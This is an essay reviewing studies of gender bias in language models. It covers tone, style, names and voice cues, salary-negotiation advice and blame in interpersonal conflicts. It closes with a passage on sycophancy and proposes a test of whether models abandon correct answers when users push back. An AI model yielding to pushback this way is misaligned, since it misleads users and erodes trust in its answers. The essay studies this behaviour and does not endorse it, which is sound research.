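Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, came to the opposite conclusion. They asked six models for feedback on a different set of 600 student essays, and attributed each essay in turn to John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school and Alex at a mixed school. They converted each piece of feedback to an embedding and measured the distance between the versions.

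The feedback John and Emily received differed significantly in GPT-5 mini (effect size about 0.2), GPT-4o mini (about 0.6) and Llama 3 8B (just over 1). Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant difference. In the persuasion study, by contrast, every model changed its tone.

However, an embedding distance doesn't show whether one version was kinder, stricter or more helpful. Part of the distance could come from a model greeting Emily or John by name, and part from the type of school, which changed along with the student's gender.

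Du and colleagues therefore looked at the wording of feedback from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. Like Tan and colleagues, they found that feedback to girls was more personal and emotional. They also concluded that it was more directive, while feedback to boys gave more support to the student's independence, but the evidence for this is thin. In GPT-4o mini's feedback, the measure of supportive wording was 28 per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. If Emily's lower figure meant that the model treated her judgement with less respect than John's, Alex's figure would mean that it treated Alex's with the least, though the prompt gave no gender for Alex. The figures also come from samples of only 50 texts, taken from groups that had already separated clearly.

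In another test, Du and colleagues left the student's gender out of the prompt and swapped gendered words within the essays. Changing male words to female ones altered the feedback from all six models, but changing female words to male ones did not. Gender alone can't explain this, because both comparisons involve a male version and a female version of the same essay. Several essays discussed an article about the "Seagoing Cowboys", and an essay about "Seagoing Cowgirls" no longer matches it. That mismatch could partly explain the change in feedback.

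### Should a model adapt its tone to gender?

People often adjust their tone to their readers, so it would be odd to want a model that never did. Tan and colleagues accept that adapting to a student may be better than ignoring who the student is, if the approach is explicit and accountable. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) note in *Stereotype or Personalization?* that users often want personalised recommendations. They studied race and found that models gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether or not users had revealed their race on purpose. They argue that a chatbot should tell users when their identity has influenced its answer.

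Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) write in *Personalization Without Stereotyping* that one benchmark for models that process speech rewards replies tailored to the speaker's gender even if the speaker hasn't asked for this, while bias tests can penalise similar behaviour. They consider such tailoring desirable only when someone explicitly requests it.

The main problem with the defence is that the models in these experiments had so little information about the individual. A manager who writes warmly to Anna may have learned that she likes it, but a model given only the words "my female coworker" must rely on an average. The small average gender difference in tentative language that Leaper and Robnett found, for example, would be a poor guide to how any one woman writes.

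It isn't clear that women and men want different tones from a chatbot. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), 312 people tried to find an embassy on a map with help from a chatbot that was either friendly or direct. The friendly chatbot raised satisfaction by six points on a scale from 19 to 133, and 76% of its users found the embassy, compared with 62% for the direct one. The friendly chatbot also repeated its directions when people seemed confused, so tone may not explain all of the difference. A separate group that used plain written instructions did best.

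The benefit of the friendly chatbot did not differ significantly between women and men. The estimated benefit was larger for women, and the study was too small to rule out a real difference. Men also did slightly better with the friendly version, though not significantly. Giving women the friendly chatbot and men the direct one would therefore have had no clear advantage for anyone, and might have left some men worse off. Derner and colleagues reject assigning styles by gender and recommend letting users choose.

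Ambilduke and colleagues had trouble finding ways for a model to adapt to gender without relying on a stereotype. They settled on health questions whose answers depend on biological sex and on products that differ only in their label, such as men's and women's razors. Neither case concerns tone. Stating the speaker's gender in text generally made the eight models they tested better at adapting on request, but it also made them produce more stereotypes when not asked to adapt.

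A rule based on requests is also hard to apply when one person asks and another reads. Someone who requests an argument for a female audience has arguably asked the model to adapt its tone for women who made no such request themselves. A style setting wouldn't help a coworker who receives a message somebody else requested, or a pupil whose teacher filled in the gender field. In those cases, the person asking could instead describe the reader with a detail such as "she hates small talk", which is far more useful to a model than "female".

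## Do models respond to gender when it is only hinted at?

People seldom tell a chatbot their gender, but their phrasing, name or voice may hint at it. Phrasing slightly changes what some older models write, though probably not because they infer the user's gender. The user's name usually has very little effect. Voice has a larger effect, at least on models that can distinguish women's voices from men's.

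### Hedges, tag questions and "we"

The fullest test of phrasing is *It's How You Ask*, by Katherine Van Koevering and Anjalie Field of Johns Hopkins University. They took 427 requests (200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters) from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles, using features that linguists have found more often in women's or in men's language. The women's style was less direct and had more hedges, tag questions and expressive adjectives such as "lovely". It also used "we" and "our" where the men's style used "I" and "my".

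One user wanted help with a cover letter for a sailing instructor. The men's version began "Compose an opening cover letter". The women's version included "maybe we could work together to sort of polish up", "don't you think?" and "don't you agree?"

GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a three-billion-parameter Llama model each received both versions. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other three are small, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of December 2026.

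Models generally wrote simpler text in response to women's-style requests, with shorter words and scores that indicated easier reading on readability formulas, which use the length of words and sentences. The pattern was clearest in emails and job applications. Resignation letters showed few differences, but with only 27 pairs, the study could easily have missed some.

GPT-4's text was also less formal after women's-style requests. The formality score rises with nouns and adjectives and falls with pronouns and verbs. Emails averaged 60.2 for the women's style and 63.1 for the men's, and job applications 66.0 and 67.7. For resignation letters the paper gives two different p-values, 0.033 in the text and 0.239 in the table, so that result is unreliable. The politeness of GPT-4's text did not differ, although the women's-style requests were far more polite. Confident wording was slightly more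 common after women's-style requests in all three kinds of document, but the difference was not significant.

According to the abstract, women's-style requests draw shorter, simpler and less formal responses across three document types and four models. The tables support a narrower claim, since the formality results come from GPT-4 alone and length differed mainly in GPT-4's emails. That difference in length was no longer significant when Van Koevering and Field repeated the experiment with names added. Word variety in the original emails differed in the opposite direction, with a higher share of distinct words after women's-style requests. This probably doesn't mean a richer vocabulary, since short texts have less room for repetition.

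Simpler text is not always worse. Most people would rather receive a plain email about a meeting than an elaborate one, but an employer may take long words in a job application as a sign of ability. When GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of its own job applications and resignation letters, it judged the writer of the men's-style text more competent in 25 pairs and the writer of the women's-style text more competent in 11. It called 67 pairs a tie, and two verdicts were unusable. GPT-4 judged each pair only once and did not judge any emails, so this is only weak evidence that employers might notice a difference.

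### Are models just copying the request?

A model might write plainly because the request was plain. Van Koevering and Field tested this in GPT-4 by checking how well a feature of the request, such as its readability, predicted the same feature of the response. It explained between 0.3% of the variation (for word length in emails) and 34% (for the number of different words in job applications), so at least 66% had some other source.

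They also checked whether the differences came from hedges, tag questions, "we" and expressive adjectives that GPT-4 had carried over into its own text. Together, these features explained 34% of the variation in the length of emails but under 1% of the variation in their readability. The features accounted for part of the gap between the two styles on only a few measures.

The first check is weaker than it looks because most of the variation between emails comes from their topics, which copying doesn't need to explain. If the reading level of emails had a standard deviation of two school grades (an invented figure) and the two styles differed by 0.35 of a grade, style would explain less than 1% of the variation. Copying that explained just 3% could then still account for the whole gap. The second check is better because it tests the gap directly, but it covers only four features.

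The rewriting may also have changed the task as well as the style. In one example, a student wanted to email a professor about a homework grade. The men's version said "I need to email my professor", while the women's version asked the model to "guide me on how to write an email", which a model might answer with advice rather than a draft. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites kept the original task, so such changes were probably uncommon.

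A bigger worry is that raters found the women's versions less realistic, scoring them 3.35 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.33 for the men's versions and 4.37 for real requests. Requests for emails averaged nine hedges in the women's style and about three in the men's. The experiment therefore compares an exaggerated version of how women write with something close to ordinary requests.

### Requests for code

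Computer code makes a useful comparison because researchers can run it to see whether it works. In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) collected real coding conversations from 15 men and 13 women. The women used more personal pronouns and more hedges, often in phrases such as "can you". When the researchers gave some of these prompts to several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the quality of the code didn't differ by the user's gender or by whether the request was direct or indirect.

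In a second study, 59 people, about three-quarters of them men, solved the same two programming tasks with a model of their choice. They heard the first task as a recording, so they had to put it in their own words. Women's and men's code passed the tests at similar rates.

Janzen and colleagues then asked other models to review the code. The reviewers approved women's code 70.6% of the time and men's 62.9%. The researchers interpret this as a bias in favour of women, but that conclusion is premature. Their analysis treated 1,067 reviews of only 97 pieces of code as independent, so chance could easily explain a gap this large. The reviewers may also have responded to real differences in the code that the tests missed.

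The third study used artificial prompts. The "female" ones contained adjectives about clarity and collaboration, the "male" ones contained adjectives about performance and efficiency, and some also introduced the user as Sarah or Jack. Between 54% and 57% of the code passed its tests, whichever prompt the models received. "Female" prompts produced longer code that was easier to maintain, and "male" prompts produced more compact code. The adjectives alone could explain this difference, without any response to gender, because a request for clarity should produce clearer code and a request for efficiency should produce leaner code.

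### The user's name

A first name hints at gender without changing the request. In their second experiment, Van Koevering and Field added "Sign off as" and a name to each prompt, using the ten most common women's and men's names in the 1990 US census. No measure differed significantly by name. The effects of style on simplicity were about the same size as in the first experiment.

The table averages their published results for each style and each kind of name. A higher reading ease score means simpler text, and the grade is the American school year whose pupils should be able to follow the text.

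| Measure | Women's style | Men's style | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, reading ease | 53.03 | 51.35 | 51.68 | 52.70 |
| Emails, grade | 9.58 | 9.93 | 9.75 | 9.76 |
| Job applications, reading ease | 34.25 | 30.69 | 32.59 | 32.36 |
| Job applications, grade | 13.28 | 13.73 | 13.54 | 13.47 |

Even the differences between styles were modest, at about a third of a grade for emails and just under half a grade for job applications. In job applications, style clearly had a larger effect than names. The contrast was smaller in emails, where reading ease differed by 1.7 points between styles and by 1.0 between names, with slightly harder text for women's names. The gap between names could well be due to chance, but it is too large to conclude that names have no effect.

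OpenAI had reached a similar view of its own product two years earlier, in the study by Eloundou and colleagues. ChatGPT can remember a user's name and use it in later conversations. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had a language model compare the replies that different names received and flag harmful stereotypes. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reported such stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall, rising to around 1% in some subject areas with older models. Open-ended tasks with long replies had the highest rates, especially requests for a story. Among the models, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rates, while the newer ones stayed below 1% on every task.

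Those models are now outdated, and the rates exclude any difference that the judging model rated harmless. Even a low rate can affect many people, since 0.1% of a million replies is a thousand.

Outside researchers later also found that names have weak effects. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions with six different cues to the user's gender, race or age. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, were already fairly old. The researchers tested 24 combinations of a task and a characteristic for significant differences between groups.

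| Cue | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation) | 1 of 24 |
| Past conversations by real people | 9 of 24 |
| Characteristic stated in the user's own message | 20 of 24 |

The clearest gender differences were between non-binary people and everyone else, mostly when the prompt said outright that someone was non-binary. A first name can't reliably convey this, which may be one reason names had so little effect.

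Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, which included a more recent model, GPT-5.2. They used 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about health, pay or the law, and measured how each cue shifted a model's answers from those it gave with no cue. Their main results concern race. The shifts caused by typically Black names and typically White names had a correlation of about 0.99, so adding a name changed the answers in almost the same way whichever group the name suggested. The results for gender were similar.

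Comparing prompts that have a name with prompts that have none can be misleading, because most of any change in the answers could come from the presence of a name and not from the gender it suggests.

### The user's voice

A voice is harder to disguise than a writing style, and some models now process sound directly instead of converting it to text first. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models with 1,370 recordings of everyday speech. They matched each recording of a woman with one of a man of similar age and accent saying the same words. The model had to choose which of two terms better described the speaker, such as "logical" or "emotional", or "lawyer" or "legal assistant".

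Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the strongest stereotypes. Its odds of picking the stereotypically male job were about 1.9 times as high for men's voices as for women's, and the ratio for adjectives was about 1.4. Three of the eight models (Llama-Omni, Voxtral and MERaLiON-2) showed no significant bias.

The models that could recognise a speaker's gender were the ones that stereotyped speakers by it. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the speaker's gender correctly 99% of the time, Voxtral 54% and Llama-Omni 36%. GPT-4o Audio refused to guess. Holtermann and colleagues conclude that the ability to detect gender drives the discrimination. Detection is surely necessary, since a model can't stereotype a difference it doesn't detect. But the models that recognised gender best were also generally larger and more capable, so the comparison can't show that recognition alone is enough.

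The researchers also gave the models the same words as text, with a typical woman's or man's name in front. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, the odds ratio for jobs fell from 1.9 with voice to about 1.3 with text and a name. Voice had the stronger effect in nearly all the models, with GPT-4o Audio the main exception.

These tests are quite different from ordinary conversation. The recordings contained no information about the speakers' jobs, and the instructions were to choose one of two terms, with no "I can't tell" option. When the models wrote freely about a woman and a man, Gemini 2.5 Pro used "authoritative" and "analytical" far more often for the men, and "engaging" and "collaborative" for the women. However, it was given both speakers together, saying identical words, so it could distinguish them almost only by their voices. A voice assistant helping one person with a recipe would have much less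 reason to mention such qualities.

### Why do names change some texts and not others?

Names clearly affected the reference letters and résumés described earlier, but they hardly affected emails or ChatGPT's replies to its users. The most likely reason is that a letter about Kelly has to describe her, and any adjective it uses could reflect a stereotype, while an email from Kelly about a meeting may not describe her at all.

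Job applications fit this explanation less well. The name at the bottom belongs to the person the text describes, but it made no significant difference in the sign-off experiment. The experiment may have missed an effect because it measured complexity, hedges and expressive adjectives, and a letter could become less agentic without any change in those. It also started from real requests, some of which included details about the applicant.

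None of these studies changed only whether a name belonged to the person asking or the person described. A good test would include one name for each in the same request, then swap them. If Emily's name changed the letter when it was about her but not when she had asked for it, the explanation would have much stronger support.

Names may also matter more when a prompt leaves more open, but the evidence is mixed. The letters based on full biographies suggested this, and OpenAI's high rate for stories fits it. Weeber and colleagues found something closer to the opposite. Their one open-ended task, writing about political issues, showed differences between groups in only 3 of 18 combinations of a cue and a characteristic, while yes-or-no verdicts on who was at fault in a personal dispute showed them in 11 of 18. But they scored the political texts only for stance, so they would have missed a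 change in tone or characters.

Weeber and colleagues provide better evidence that the kind of request matters, because they kept the cues and models the same across tasks. Responses differed in 10 of 18 combinations for questions about whether to see a doctor, compared with 6 of 18 for checking whether medical claims were true. Both tasks concern health, but only the first asks for advice about the user. The difference makes sense, since a user's identity seems more relevant to their own symptoms than to a fact about vaccines.

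Tonneau and colleagues traced part of the disagreement between cues to how strongly each one signalled a group to the model, and part to whatever else came with the cue. Differences in strength would help explain why a voice has more effect than a name. The cue's position may also matter. A name in the system prompt comes before the conversation, whereas "I am a woman" in the user's message sits next to the question and looks like something the user wants the model to consider.

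### Does a response to style mean the model has guessed the user's gender?

Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use writing style as a proxy for gender. To investigate, they used linear probes on the small Llama model. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, to find out what information they contain. The probes identified the style of a request with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the sign-off name with 71.7%, where guessing would give about 50%.

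The 98.8% figure for writing style is less remarkable than it sounds because the two styles differ in many words, and a program that counted hedges could probably tell most of the prompts apart. A name is a single word, and the researchers diluted its influence by averaging the activity over the whole prompt. The gap between 98.8% and 71.7% may therefore reflect how much of the prompt each cue takes up. Detecting phrases such as "maybe" and "isn't it?" also only identifies a writing style, which doesn't show that the model has a belief about who is writing.

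Both probes were most accurate at the fifth of the model's 28 layers, or stages of processing. The paper's analysis concludes that the model represents style and name gender largely separately, although the abstract treats the shared layer as a sign of shared mechanisms. When the researchers pushed the model's activity towards the women's style, the model hedged more and expressed more doubt, as one would expect if they had found its representation of hedging.

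The names experiment is the best evidence against the proxy theory. If GPT-4 had simplified its text because the style of the request suggested the user was a woman, a man's name should have weakened the effect. But job applications written in response to women's-style requests had nearly the same reading ease with a man's name (34.35) as with a woman's (34.15). This isn't conclusive, because GPT-4 may not have used the name when choosing its words. A stronger test would put "I am a man" at the start of a women's-style request.

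Style is a poor guide to gender. Janzen and colleagues trained a classifier to guess users' gender from their coding prompts. It was right 62% of the time on prompts from people who weren't in its training data, compared with 58% for always guessing "man". A large model might do better, particularly over a long conversation, but it would still often be wrong.

Real conversations also contain clues other than style. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that signs of gender, race and age in users' writing influenced models' answers about medicine, law and politics, among other subjects. Such writing is closer to everyday use than artificial rewrites. But if the women and men in a set of conversations discuss different subjects, a model may be responding to the subject rather than to gender. Weeber and colleagues did not control for this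 when they used past conversations as a cue.

Conversational style can also affect newer models. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used style as a stand-in for gender, placing simulated conversations written in an assertive or a softer style before health and safety questions. Models including GPT-5 and versions of Gemini 3 then failed on some questions that they had previously handled well. The researchers didn't compare the two styles with each other, and they note that the extra conversation may have caused some of the errors.

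A model can still treat women and men differently on average without guessing anyone's gender. If women hedge more, and hedging leads to plainer drafts, women will get plainer drafts slightly more often, as will men who hedge as much. For most users the effect should be well below the half-grade difference in the table, because the gap in tentative language that Leaper and Robnett found is much smaller than the difference between nine hedges and three.

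## Do models advise, correct and blame men and women alike?

Most of the models researchers have tested advise and blame men and women differently. They recommended lower salary requests to women than to equally qualified men, and they blamed men more than women for the same bad behaviour. Very little research has tested whether models defer more readily to a man's claims or a woman's.

### Salary targets

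The largest test of advice concerns job negotiations. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) began with 6,000 open questions modelled on ones professionals had typed into an AI negotiation coach. Each prompt stated the user's gender, an age of 35 or 45, and one of three jobs (marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant). The recommended salary was on average $2,408 higher for men, who got the higher figure at both ages in all three jobs.

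Born and colleagues then preregistered a second experiment, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data. They sent 20,000 queries to each of four models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini), none of which is among the strongest of December 2026. The candidates had the same qualifications and experience, and this time only names and pronouns indicated their gender.

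All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. The average gap was $5,820, with individual models ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. Born and colleagues distrust the average because it depends heavily on how much weight each model gets. With equal numbers of queries, it is roughly the plain average of the four gaps, and Claude contributes about two-thirds of their total. Without Claude, the average would be about $2,450. The published confidence interval for the average, $5,547 to $6,092, reflects only the random variation in these four models' answers, so a fifth model's gap could easily fall outside it. The direction of the gap, which all four models shared, is a safer conclusion than its average size.

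The gaps were small to medium relative to the spread of the recommendations, with a Cohen's d between 0.14 and 0.56. A randomly chosen recommendation for a man would be higher than a randomly chosen one for a woman 54% to 65% of the time. A woman using one of these models would see only her own recommendation, so she would have no way of noticing the gap.

The models also gave men wider salary ranges to negotiate within. Claude's ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. Born and colleagues interpret this as encouraging men to consider a broader set of outcomes. Part of the difference may follow from men's higher targets, since a range of 15% either side of a larger number covers more dollars.

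Other evidence on salary advice is weaker. Weeber and colleagues tested older models and found no statistically significant gaps between women and men. The gaps were at most $835 when the prompt stated the user's gender and at most $243 when it gave only a name. One possible reason for the contrast is that Born and colleagues combined names with pronouns, and "she" indicates gender much more clearly than a name does.

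The choice of gender cue can also change the direction of a result. In their tests of advice, Tonneau and colleagues compared the direction of the gender gap under each cue with the majority direction across cues. Individual cues disagreed with the majority in 22.6% of comparisons, though names never did. Born and colleagues found higher targets for men with both of their cues, which makes their result more convincing than if they had tested only names.

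### What to negotiate for

Born and colleagues also looked at what the models suggested asking for besides salary. In the first experiment, common items such as health and retirement benefits came up about equally often for women and men, but less common ones did not. Women received 80% of the suggestions about childcare support and 69% of those about parental leave, while men received 89% of those about working with clients and 61% of those about shares in the company. These percentages don't show how often each item came up. If a model rarely mentioned childcare, an 80% share would affect few users.

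The second experiment avoided this problem by having every model rank the same 25 items. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank the item higher for women.

| Item | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Technology and equipment | 0.75 |
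| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

Dividing 1 by the lower figures makes the two halves of the table comparable. The ratio for equity becomes 1.64, so the models favoured men on equity about as strongly as they favoured women on flexible hours.

Ten items ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men, and only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. Some of the 14 may rank higher for men only because a ranking has a fixed number of places. If a model moves remote work and parental leave up the list for women, other items must move down, even if the model associates them equally with both genders. This could explain some of the smaller differences, but probably not those for equity and relocation, which are too large.

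Born and colleagues then asked 500 US adults to rate each item from −10 (strongly associated with the family breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with the main caregiver). They compared these ratings with how much higher in importance the models had ranked each item for men than for women. The rank correlation was −0.71 (95% confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45). The more people associated an item with caregiving, the higher the models tended to rank it for women relative to men, although the models had received no information about anyone's children or home life.

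One defence of the models is that if women value flexibility more than men on average, advice that ranks it higher for women would suit more of them. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has expressed no preference is still discrimination, even when the average is accurate. They also cite research in which the gender difference in preferences for family-friendly conditions shrank when people could see the long-term cost to their pay.

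The defence is even weaker for salary targets. A candidate who asks what salary to request wants to know what the job could pay, and her preference for flexible hours doesn't change that. A model could also ask what matters to her before ranking anything.

### Blame for the same behaviour

Models' advice about work favoured men on pay, but models treated men worse than women when users described something they had done wrong. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 conflicts, each told by the person at fault, who asks for an opinion. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner, spends the money meant for the bees' winter sugar on something else, and insists that the partner trust the decision.

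Several models drafted the conflicts with placeholders for the two people, and other models checked the drafts for realism and for hidden clues to gender. Experts screened them further, and Si and colleagues then produced two versions of each conflict, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Some conflicts are intimate, such as reading a partner's messages, controlling their money or sabotaging their career. The others take place in public or at work, such as stealing a colleague's credit or making a false accusation.

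Ten models replied to both versions, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all now weaker than the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro then scored each reply on six measures. It counted punitive words and therapeutic words (those that show understanding or put the behaviour in context), and rated how serious the reply made the matter sound, from 1 to 5. It estimated how much of the reply expressed empathy with the narrator and how much instructed or accused them, and judged whether the reply put all the blame on them.

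The table averages the published results for the ten models. Each cell gives the figure for male narrators, then the one for female narrators.

| Measure | Intimate conflicts | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive words | 9.4 / 6.1 | 5.5 / 4.3 |
| Therapeutic words | 2.4 / 3.7 | 2.4 / 3.4 |
| Seriousness (1 to 5) | 3.1 / 2.7 | 2.4 / 2.4 |
| Empathy with the narrator | 12% / 21% | 17% / 21% |
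| Instruction or accusation | 68% / 53% | 47% / 39% |
| Full blame | 83% / 60% | 69% / 63% |

In intimate conflicts, every model treated men more harshly than women on all six measures. The average gap was 23 percentage points for full blame, 14 for instruction and 9 for empathy. In public conflicts, the gaps were 6, 9 and 4 points, and the models treated them as about equally serious for both genders.

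The gap varied widely between models. In intimate conflicts, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro put full blame on 76.7% of men and 39.3% of women, a gap of 37.4 points. Moonshot AI's Kimi-2.5 put full blame on 95.7% of men and 88.2% of women, a gap of only 7.5 points, but it blamed nearly everyone, which left little room for a gap. The models differed less when compared by odds. A man's odds of getting full blame were about five times a woman's with Doubao and three times with Kimi.

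The gaps narrowed but did not disappear as the behaviour became more serious. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did no better. In the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the gap in full blame rose from 25.6 points without this step to 38.4 with it.

The gaps the judge found seem to be real. When Si and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the direction of the gap stayed the same in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people with a background in sociology also compared 200 pairs of replies without seeing the prompts, and the judge agreed with their majority view 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the measure.

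However, the results can't show which gender the models treated wrongly. Every narrator in GAMA-Bench has clearly done something wrong, so full blame may often be fair, and the error would then be too much leniency towards women. Testing a version of each conflict with no stated gender would help show whether the models judge men more harshly or women more leniently than they otherwise would.

### Harsh on men, or protective of women?

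A more serious problem with the intimate conflicts is that the partner's gender changes along with the narrator's, since the male narrator has a girlfriend and the female narrator has a boyfriend. If a model blames the male narrator more, it could be because it is harsher on men, or because it judges all narrators alike but treats harm to women as more serious.

The public conflicts don't have this problem because the prompts don't specify the other person's gender. Their smaller gaps are evidence that the narrator's own gender matters. Doubao's gap in full blame fell from 37.4 points in intimate conflicts to 2.7 in public ones, but either the partner's gender or the romantic setting could be responsible. A dispute over a parking space differs from a dispute with a partner in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the larger gap in intimate conflicts comes from protecting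 girlfriends.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need four versions of each conflict, one for each combination of men and women in the two roles. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. GPT-4o rewrote the gendered words in each post, and four models judged whether the writer was to blame.

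The last two columns of the table show how the odds of the writer being blamed change when a woman replaces a man in each role. A figure below 1 means the odds are lower.

| Model | Verdicts that changed with gender | Changes that favoured women | Writer is a woman | Other person is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | × 0.65 | × 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 73% | × 0.48 | × 8.1 |
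| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 6.3% | 64% | × 0.74 | × 3.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 19.1% | 64% | × 0.91 | × 2.7 |

Both explanations are partly right. The models were more lenient towards women who described their own behaviour, with odds of blame 9% to 52% lower. But the other person's gender had a much larger effect. In one post, a man refused to move closer to his partner's university because of the cost. All four models cleared him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

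The ninefold increase in the odds of blame for a given post changed only a small share of verdicts because most posts were so clear that gender made no difference to the outcome. If the odds of blame start at 1 to 1,000, multiplying them by nine still leaves the writer almost certain to be cleared.

Changing one partner's gender, as in the university example, also turns a same-sex couple into a mixed one, and a model might judge the two kinds of relationship differently. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts about friends, relatives, colleagues and others who were not romantic partners. The odds of blame were still about two to four times as high when the person on the receiving end was a woman. Leniency towards female writers remained significant in three of the four models.

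The comparison between the two roles may still be somewhat unfair. The writer is "I" throughout a post, so a single label may be the only sign of the writer's gender, while "she" or "he" repeatedly marks the other person's. In a check of 50 rewritten posts, all of them conveyed the other person's intended gender, but only 92% conveyed the writer's. The writer's gender might have had a larger effect if the cue had been clearer.

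Even so, the results suggest that concern for girlfriends explains much of the gap in GAMA-Bench's intimate conflicts. The two studies had no models in common, so this is an inference.

Sharma and colleagues also had the models rate the other person on scales from 1 to 10. When that person was a woman, the models rated her as more vulnerable, more reasonable and more deserving of sympathy, and as less responsible for the conflict and less in control of it. This pattern resembles benevolent sexism. The differences were mostly below half a point, but they went in the same direction in all four models.

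Forum readers agreed with some of the protective verdicts. They had blamed the writer in 44% of the posts where Llama switched to blaming the writer once the other person was a woman, compared with 17% of the posts where its verdict stayed the same. If the readers were right to blame the writer in those posts, Llama's mistake was excusing the writer when the other person was a man.

### Older tests with married couples

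The same preference for women appeared in earlier models. In *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024) wrote 29 short disagreements between spouses over issues such as childcare, money and sex. In one, a spouse wants to send the children to private school and the other prefers public school. The researchers gave the spouses women's, men's and gender-neutral names and had the model choose who was right.

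All 13 models favoured women over people with gender-neutral names, and favoured both over men. Levy and colleagues scored each choice as −1 if the model picked the first person named and +1 if it picked the second. To measure the preference for women, they subtracted the average score when the woman was named first from the average when the man was named first, which cancels out any tendency to pick the first or second name. The result ranges from −2 (the model always picked the man) to 2 (it always picked the woman).

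A bias score *B* can be turned into the share of disputes in which the model sided with the woman:

share = (B + 2) / 4

GPT-4o scored 0.386, which means it sided with the woman about 60% of the time. The highest score was 1.269 (82%), for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, and the lowest was 0.218 (55%), for the largest Llama 2 model. These models are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

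Sixteen of the disagreements gave one spouse a traditionally male position, such as insisting that the other stay at home with the children. The models tended to side with the spouse in the traditionally female position, even when that spouse had a man's name. Because this test swapped the names, a preference for the less powerful spouse would not look like a preference for women, as it could in some other tests. The study still can't distinguish harshness towards one spouse from protectiveness towards the other, because the models could side with a wife only by ruling against her spouse.

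In a newer test, Weeber and colleagues found that models' verdicts on personal disputes differed between female and male users only when the prompt stated the user's gender, and then by no more than about three percentage points. They changed only the user's gender, so the small effect fits what Sharma and colleagues found for writers.

### Does less correction mean more deference?

These studies measured advice and blame, which are only indirect signs of deference. A model that spends less of its reply instructing someone leaves more of the decision to them, so by that measure the models tested in GAMA-Bench deferred more to women who had behaved badly. Empathy is a poorer sign, because a model can express sympathy at length and then tell someone exactly what to do. Similarly, the warmer messages that Pauli and colleagues collected were still meant to persuade their readers.

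A model can also blame a woman less because it treats her as less capable of making her own decisions. If it excuses her because she must have felt insecure, it attributes her decision to insecurity instead of accepting her judgement. GAMA-Bench's therapeutic words include this kind of explanation, so a high count of them may reflect pity as much as respect.

The salary advice differs because the users had expressed no wishes for a model to accept or reject. In Born and colleagues' study, models steered women towards flexibility and men towards money. This would poorly suit both ambitious women and men who would gladly trade salary for time with their children. Still, the lower salary targets for women are a reason to doubt that models defer to women in general.

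*Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* comes closer to testing whose judgement a model accepts, because a woman and a man each propose a course of action and then swap proposals. The swap changed 6% to 10% of decisions, depending on the model. The changed decisions mostly favoured the woman, but overall the models chose her proposal only 52% to 55% of the time. The lean is small, and the models were choosing between two other people's proposals, not deciding whether to change an answer of their own.

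### Giving way to a claim

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user "sycophancy". *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes deference from receptiveness, which means engaging with someone's view without necessarily adopting it. It describes two common tests. Researchers either change the user's stated opinion and see whether the model's answer changes too, or push back after the model answers.

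Either test would work for gender. Suppose a user asks which planet has the most moons, gets the correct answer, and replies, "I'm a woman who teaches science, and I'm sure that's wrong." Another user sends the same reply with "man" in place of "woman". If, over many such questions, the model dropped its correct answer more often for one gender, it would be deferring more to that gender.

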